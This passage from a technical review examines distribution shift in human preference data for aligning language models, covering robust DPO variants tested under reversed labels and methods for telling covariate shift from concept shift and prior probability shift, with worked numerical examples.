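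They also tested larger models on a public leaderboard. With Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 62% to 75% and lowered the multi-step reasoning score from 44% to 36%. These tasks have fixed criteria for success, so the scores provide little evidence about how KLDPO handles changing preferences.

### Tests with reversed labels

Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and responses fixed and changed only the preference probabilities, which is exactly the kind of shift in their set. A reward model supplied the true probability q*, and they trained on

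q_α = (1 − α) q* + α (1 − q*)

which is what raters would produce if a fraction α of their labels were reversed. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, according to a reward model. Dr. DPO is an earlier robust method.

| Method | No reversals | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
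| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

At α = 0.3, a true preference of 90% appears as 66% in the training data, which is weaker but still favors the same response. DPO-PRO allows for true preferences being weaker than the data show, when they are stronger, and all three versions did worse than ordinary DPO.

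At α = 0.6, a true preference of 90% appears as 42%, so the training data favour the wrong response in every pair. DPO-PRO performed best, especially with the largest radius, because it learned less from these bad labels. It could not have discovered the true preferences. Every training probability lies between 40% and 60%, and at ρ = 0.1 the loss for such pairs is lowest when the policy stays at its reference model.

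The shift was also often too large for the set to include the truth. For a true preference of 80% and α = 0.3, the radius would have to be about 0.14, and the largest radius Kim and colleagues tried was 0.1.

### Tests of the three levels in TPO

Jian and Yang used short texts about emotions to build a separate test for each level. For group shift, they sorted the data into six clusters that ranged from 40% to 3% of the training data but had equal shares of the test data. For prompt shift, they replaced at most one word in each prompt with a synonym. For preference shift, they changed the reward from 20% anger and 80% fear to 80% anger and 20% fear. They also trained versions of TPO with only one of the three components. The table shows average accuracy over three runs with Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

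| Training method | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 83.2% | 82.9% |
| Group component only | 83.0% | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| Prompt component only | 82.8% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Preference component only | 82.8% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| Full TPO | 84.6% | 85.5% | 85.4% |

The components did not each protect mainly against their own shift. The matching component was clearly the best of the three only under prompt shift, if at all. The prompt component did better than the preference component under preference shift, and the three were almost equal under group shift. With Llama 3.2 1B, the preference component was the best of the three in every shifted test, though by small margins.

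The tests apply the kinds of shift that the three levels guard against, but the sizes don't always match. Moving from the training shares to equal shares is a total variation distance of 0.32, while the largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried was 0.2. The preference test seems milder than it sounds, because ordinary DPO scored 86.9% without any shift and lost only four points when the reward changed from mostly fear to mostly anger. The two rewards probably agree on most of these pairs.

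Some of TPO's benefit is unrelated to shift. With Llama 3.2 3B, TPO was 5.3 points more accurate than DPO on unshifted data and 5.2 points more accurate on average across the shifted tests, so the penalties may just have reduced overfitting in that model. The Qwen 2.5 0.5B results are stronger evidence of robustness to shift, because TPO gained only 0.1 points without shift and 2.6 points with it.

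### The cost of caution

Kim and colleagues object that when an uncertainty set covers the whole record, the worst case can put weight on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur, which slows improvement on ordinary data. This objection applies more to the exact uncertainty sets than to the algorithms, because KLDPO and the method of Mandal and colleagues put weight only on observed records. But those algorithms can still concentrate the weight on a few records. The average accuracy of Mandal and colleagues' reward model fell from 72.9% at a radius of ρ = 0.2 to 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1. They attribute the decline to requiring robustness against too large a class of shifts, and recommend a moderate radius.

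Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires more data than the one for ordinary DPO. Their bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks with sample size n as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO, and they leave open whether a better proof could match DPO's rate. The rate for TPO is also n^(−1/4), but there n is the size of the smallest group, so one rare group can weaken the guarantee for the whole model.

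Kim and colleagues treat only the preferences as uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) does the same for rankings of several responses and reports little loss of performance with clean labels. Jian and Yang instead give each level its own radius, so a developer can set any of them to zero.

A narrower set can still make training too cautious. When GPT-4o-mini judged Kim and colleagues' models trained without reversed labels, DPO won 43.8% of comparisons, and DPO-PRO won 43.2%, 41.7% and 40.3% as the radius grew. Kim and colleagues also had a language model write rules for choosing which mothers a health programme should phone. On this task, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO 55.0% without reversed labels, while DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO 45.0% with labels reversed at α = 0.3. Reversing labels should not improve a method, so the rise in DPO-PRO's win rate suggests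 that results on this task vary a lot between runs.

Separate radii also require the developer to choose more values. Jian and Yang chose theirs by accuracy on unshifted validation data, which can show when a radius lowers that accuracy too much but not whether it is large enough for a future shift. They call for better ways to choose the radii.

### Protection without new labels

A developer can use robust training without ever finding out which shift occurred. If the new distribution Q is anywhere in U, then

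average loss under Q ≤ maximum average loss over U

and training has already made the right-hand side as small as it can. The guarantee holds for new prompts, new preferences or a mixture, provided that U allows for them. It says nothing about a distribution outside U. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which factors may change and by how much. Earlier collection rounds can help, for instance if the share of coding prompts has never moved by more than ten points between batches.

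Even when the guarantee holds, the model does not learn what raters now want. Suppose 70% of raters preferred a to b in the old data, and the developer allows for this share to rise or fall by some number of points. The table shows the average loss if the share stays at 70% and if it falls to 30%.

| Training | Predicted share for a | Loss if 70% still prefer a | Loss if 30% now prefer a |
|---|---|---|---|
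| Ordinary, old labels | 70% | 0.611 | 0.950 |
| Robust, up to 10 points | 60% | 0.632 | 0.795 |
| Robust, 20 points or more | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Ordinary, new labels | 30% | 0.950 | 0.611 |

A wider allowance moves the prediction closer to an even split but never past it. Even with an allowance of 40 points, which includes the true new share, the model predicts an even split between a and b, because the old labels don't indicate whether preferences will move toward b or further toward a. The model needs new labels to rank b first.

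## How to tell which kind of shift has occurred

A developer needs to know which shift occurred to use importance weighting, discounting or relabelling, but not to use robust training. Usually the developer has two rounds of records and a symptom, such as a reward model that agrees with raters less often than before.

### What two rounds of data cannot show

Monitoring systems often track prompt lengths, average reward and the reward model's confidence. These depend only on z, so if P(z) stays the same, they do too, however much P(c | z) changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in a test of label-free monitoring, where none of the indicators changed at all when only the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed.

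New labels solve the problem only for inputs that both rounds share. Suppose the old pairs all contain short answers and the new pairs all contain long ones. If new raters prefer the more cautious of two long answers 60% of the time, the old labels can't show whether the old raters would have done the same or the opposite. Chen and Xia (2026) prove more generally, in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, that outside the range of the old inputs, the old P(c | z) can take any value without contradicting the old data, so the average difference between the two rules over the new inputs has no definite value.

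Chen and Xia's alternative matches each new input with nearby old ones and compares their labels. This always produces an estimate, but the estimate can be misleading. If raters prefer the more detailed of two short answers and the less detailed of two long ones, matching a new long pair with an old short one can register as concept shift even though the raters' rule never changed. Noisy labels also inflate the estimate. Suppose 70% of raters choose the first response in every matched pair, in both rounds. Old and new labels then differ 42% of the time, so the estimate is 0.42 although nothing has changed. If the share fell to 30% in the new round, the estimate would be 0.58 and the true change 0.40. Chen and Xia prove that this inflation disappears when labels contain no noise, but preference labels contain a lot of it.

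### Relabelling old and new pairs

The most direct test is to have old and new raters each label both old and new pairs. In this invented example, the table shows how often a reward model agrees with the raters:

| | Old pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Old raters | 72% | 68% |
| New raters | 65% | 60% |

Ordinary records would contain only the 72% and the 60%, which show a fall of 12 points but not its cause. Le and colleagues faced this problem when they compared public datasets. The other two cells show that changing only the raters lowers the figure by 7 points and changing only the pairs lowers it by 4. Changing both lowers it by 1 point more than the sum of these, because the new raters differ from the old ones slightly more on new pairs.

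If the old raters have left, new raters can still label the old pairs. The 7-point drop from 72% to 65% is then attributed to the change in raters, and the 5-point drop from 65% to 60%, which includes the extra point, is attributed to the change in pairs.

With 1,000 labels per cell, each for a different pair, the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The 1-point combination effect has a standard error of about 3.0 points, and reducing that error to half a point would take about 35,000 labels per cell. Giving both groups of raters the same pairs helps because differences in difficulty between pairs cancel out.

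Old raters may also have changed their minds since the first round. To check, the developer can ask them to judge some of the old pairs again. Both groups should use the same instructions and interface, and see old and new pairs mixed in random order.

The raters' overall agreement with the reward model can hide a concept shift. If raters move towards the model's choice on a tenth of pairs and away from it on another tenth, overall agreement stays the same. The developer should therefore also compare the raters' choices pair by pair.

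A 7-point fall also does not explain why the raters differ. If the new raters shared the old raters' preferences but reversed 16% of their labels at random, agreement would also drop from 72% to 65%. The two groups may instead have read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer consistently when they see the same item again, so repeating questions would not reveal the problem. The remedy in that case is to clarify the instructions.

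### A fixed set of pairs in every round

An easier method is to include the same set of pairs in every round. Because z is fixed, any change in how often raters choose each response, beyond chance variation, is concept shift. The fixed set fills the cell for new raters on old pairs each time, without bringing back the old raters.

Relabeling a fixed set of pairs can't replace labels on new pairs, because it doesn't show how much accuracy the reward model loses on the new pairs or whether the raters' change is larger there. After several generations of models, the responses in the fixed pairs may also look nothing like current ones. A developer can add some pairs from each round and keep them for several rounds, so that consecutive rounds always have pairs in common. The developer still needs rater IDs to separate the effect of new raters from that of returning raters who changed their minds.

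A small fixed set can also miss drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled text from research papers, with 80 repeated items hidden among the rest. On the repeats, one annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which could easily be chance. But the same annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. That rise may reflect drift that the repeats were too few to detect, although the comparison assumes the two batches contained similar items.

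### Two classifiers that predict the round

When relabelling is impossible, a developer can look for concept shift in the records themselves. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, starts with equal numbers of records from the two rounds and trains two classifiers to predict which round a record came from. The input classifier sees only z. The full classifier sees z and c. Each classifier's loss is the average, over records kept out of training, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct round. Then

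covariate shift: I = ln 2 − loss of the input classifier

concept shift: D = loss of the input classifier − loss of the full classifier

A classifier that learned nothing would give each round a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. *I* measures how much information the inputs give about the round, and *D* measures how much the choice adds. If raters follow the same rule in both rounds, the choice adds nothing once *z* is known, so *D* is zero with ideal classifiers, however much the inputs have changed.

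For example, suppose both rounds contain the same pairs, and the share of raters preferring a falls from 70% to 30% on every pair. The input classifier's loss can't be lower than 0.693. When a rater chooses a, the label is 70% likely to come from the old round, which lowers the full classifier's loss to 0.611, so D is 0.082. In the earlier example of unidentified raters, where the share fell from 65% to 50%, D would be only 0.012. D reaches its maximum of 0.693 only if the labels contain no noise and all of them reverse.

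Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets, some synthetic and some from records of electricity prices and forest cover. Each measure received a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably it gave higher readings for concept shift than for covariate shift, with 0.5 expected by chance. The two-classifier measure and a nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity both scored 1.0, while the other eight scored between 0 and 0.90. One of those eight trains a model on each dataset in a pair and tests it on the other. Its reading rose from 0.001 to 0.346 under covariate shift alone, because each model made errors on unfamiliar inputs.

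The measure also detected changed labelling rules. When the labels of two easily confused forest types were swapped in a region holding 22% of the data, D was nine standard errors above its normal level, while measures based on inputs alone detected no shift. In a test on image labels from real annotators, it detected the random corruption of 10% of the labels. It found no difference between the labels of fast and slow annotators, or between those of more and less accurate ones, so any such differences were too small for it to detect.

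In preference data, the first response wins half the time if the order is random and position has no effect, so c doesn't help identify the round without z. The full classifier has to learn how z and c interact, for instance that raters in the new round chose the longer response more often. A linear classifier given z and c as separate features would miss this, so Oda adds products of the two.

D also can't exceed the input classifier's loss. If a new language model wrote the second round's responses, the classifier may identify the round from their style almost every time. With an input loss of 0.05, D would be at most 0.05 even if every rater had reversed every preference. Oda treats a low D in such cases as inconclusive.

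Imperfect classifiers add error in both directions:

D − ε₂ ≤ measured value ≤ D + ε₁

Here ε₁ is the input classifier's loss above the best possible, and ε₂ is the same for the full classifier. A weak input classifier can therefore cause a false alarm, and a weak full classifier can hide a real shift. In a case Oda built to produce a false alarm, linear classifiers gave a reading of 0.024 when the true value was zero. That is twice the reading the change from 65% to 50% should produce.

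### Testing for prior probability shift as well

Oda's two classifiers don't distinguish concept shift from prior probability shift, which also changes P(c | z). Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, test each factor separately, using classifiers to estimate the KL divergence between the rounds. Besides the earlier split into covariate and concept shift, the divergence has a second one:

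KL(z, c) = KL(c) + KL(z | c)

The tests of the four factors should find these patterns:

| Kind of shift | P(z) | P(c \| z) | P(c) | P(z \| c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Changes | Same | May change | Usually changes |
| Prior probability | Usually changes | Usually changes | Changes | Same |
| Concept, strict definition | Same | Changes | May change | Usually changes |

Polo and colleagues tried this on written food reviews with star ratings. They assigned reviews to two datasets based only on the rating, which creates a pure prior probability shift. Except when the shift was very small, the tests detected changes in every factor but P(z | c), as they should. A developer who tested only P(c | z) would have mistaken the prior shift for concept shift.

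The test of P(c | z) is less reliable than the others. It draws artificial labels from an estimate of P(c | z), so it controls false alarms only to the extent that the estimate is accurate. A Bradley-Terry model would be a poor choice for estimating P(c | z) when preferences conflict, as in the example with responses A, B and C.

### Dividing a fall in accuracy

A change in the data may have little effect on a reward model. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore divide the fall in performance itself. They compare the two rounds on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

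S(z) ∝ P_old(z) P_new(z) / (P_old(z) + P_new(z))

The method moves from the old data to the new in three steps. It changes the inputs from the old mix to the shared mix, then replaces the old labels with new ones, then changes the inputs from the shared mix to the new mix. The changes in accuracy at each step add up to the total change in accuracy between the old data and the new.

In another invented example, old raters agree with the reward model on 75% of casual questions and 60% of coding questions, while new raters agree on 72% and 57%. Casual questions fall from 80% of the data to 20%, and the formula gives a shared mix of half casual and half coding questions.

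| Questions | Raters | Agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix | Old | 72.0% | |
| Shared mix | Old | 67.5% | −4.5 |
| Shared mix | New | 64.5% | −3.0 |
| New mix | New | 60.0% | −4.5 |

The total is again 12 points, but here the questions account for 9 and the raters for 3. Nobody had to relabel anything, because both rounds already included both types of question.

For real data, a developer trains a classifier to predict from z which round a record came from. If the rounds are the same size, each old record is weighted by its predicted probability of being new, and each new record by its predicted probability of being old. These weights can't exceed 1, so a few records can't dominate as they can in importance weighting. If the rounds have no inputs in common, S does not exist and the method fails.

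Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted whether people had jobs. The model was trained on census data from West Virginia and was 70% accurate there, but only 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in P(c | z), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to changes in the inputs. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Leaving out education had made a difference between the two populations look like concept shift, as an unrecorded change in the rater pool does.

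The answer also depends on how the method represents the inputs. Cai and colleagues examined two models that classified the same labeled satellite images. Both lost about seven points of accuracy on images from later years. Using each model's internal representation as the input, the method attributed almost all of the ordinary model's loss to covariate shift. The other model's training had made its representations of old and new images hard to tell apart, and the method attributed 5.3 points of its loss to concept shift.

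### AI-simulated consumer panels

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, apply the same idea to companies that survey language models in place of customers. The input z is a person's demographic profile, and the label is an answer to a survey question. If m(z) is the average answer for people with profile z, the panel's error is

Σ [P_people(z) − P_panel(z)] m_people(z) + Σ P_panel(z) [m_people(z) − m_panel(z)]

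The first sum is the error from simulating the wrong mix of people, and the second is the error from giving the wrong answers for those people. Reweighting the panel can remove only the first error.

Tigre and Souto used data in which Falcon-40B, an open language model, simulated 2,286 real respondents to a 2016 US election survey. Each respondent rated the political parties from 0 to 100. The simulated and real respondents had identical profiles, so nearly all the error came from the model's answers. On average, the model rated the Democratic Party 18.7 points too low when simulating Democrats and 3.0 points too high when simulating Republicans.

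They then used the whole panel to estimate the views of particular groups, which introduced covariate shift:

| Target group and party rated | Error before reweighting | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats, Democratic Party | 33.1 points | 21.6 points |
| Older Republicans, Republican Party | 28.8 points | 14.5 points |

Reweighting to correct the panel's composition removed about a third of the error for young Democrats and half for older Republicans. The remaining error came from how the model answered.

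The size of that remaining error depends on the task. In a second dataset, GPT-4.1-mini simulated 2,058 people. Its answers about buying groceries at given prices had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the real people's answers. On a test of the conjunction fallacy, a common reasoning error, the correlation was only 0.39. A company that had checked the model on prices could not assume it would answer other questions well.

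Correcting the answers requires human data. Tigre and Souto withdrew an earlier correction after finding that its term for concept shift cancelled out. Their new method combines human answers with a record of everyone invited to respond. It worked when the chance of responding depended only on recorded information, but estimates for the election survey were off by 5 to 6 points when that chance depended on the missing answers. A preference dataset could have the same problem if raters skip pairs they have no clear opinion on.

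### Applying the methods to preference pairs

None of these papers tests its method on pairs of chatbot responses. The closest tests use single texts, such as Polo and colleagues' food reviews. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a toxic-comment classifier that was 1.3 points less accurate on comments mentioning women. It found evidence of covariate shift but no evidence that P(c | z) had changed. It represented each comment as an embedding of 768 numbers. A preference record has a prompt and two responses, so embedding all three the same way would produce 2,304 numbers.

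That is well beyond the range Oda tested. In those experiments, only two dimensions mattered and the rest were noise. With 6,000 records per round, random-forest classifiers separated the two kinds of shift perfectly in up to 128 dimensions but failed at 256. Gradient boosting, a different type of classifier, still worked at 256, and at 512 with 12,000 records per round. The readings shrank towards zero as dimensions increased, so a real concept shift in long texts could easily look like no shift.

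A developer can reduce the number of dimensions by using a few features, such as topic, length and formatting, but a change in any omitted feature can then look like concept shift. Suppose raters have always preferred answers with sources, and a new model starts to cite sources in its longer answers. If the features include length but not sources, the raters will seem to have started preferring longer answers.

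Repeated labels would help, but few datasets have many. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has 75, so the estimated rate of agreement has a standard error of at least five percentage points. When each pair has a single label, the developer can estimate P(c | z) only by averaging over pairs that seem similar, which again depends on the choice of features.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps, but many lack the logs that show how tasks were assigned to raters. Without those logs or rater IDs, a developer may see that choices changed in a certain week but can't tell whether different people made them.

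Keeping each person's answers in order can reveal a temporary lapse. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) used ordered image labels from 2,571 people. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one annotator's accuracy fell to about 15% between roughly the 100th and 120th images and then recovered. Accuracy could be measured because the images had correct labels. Preference data lacks such labels, so a developer looking for a similar lapse would need other raters' choices on the same pairs, or earlier choices by the same person.
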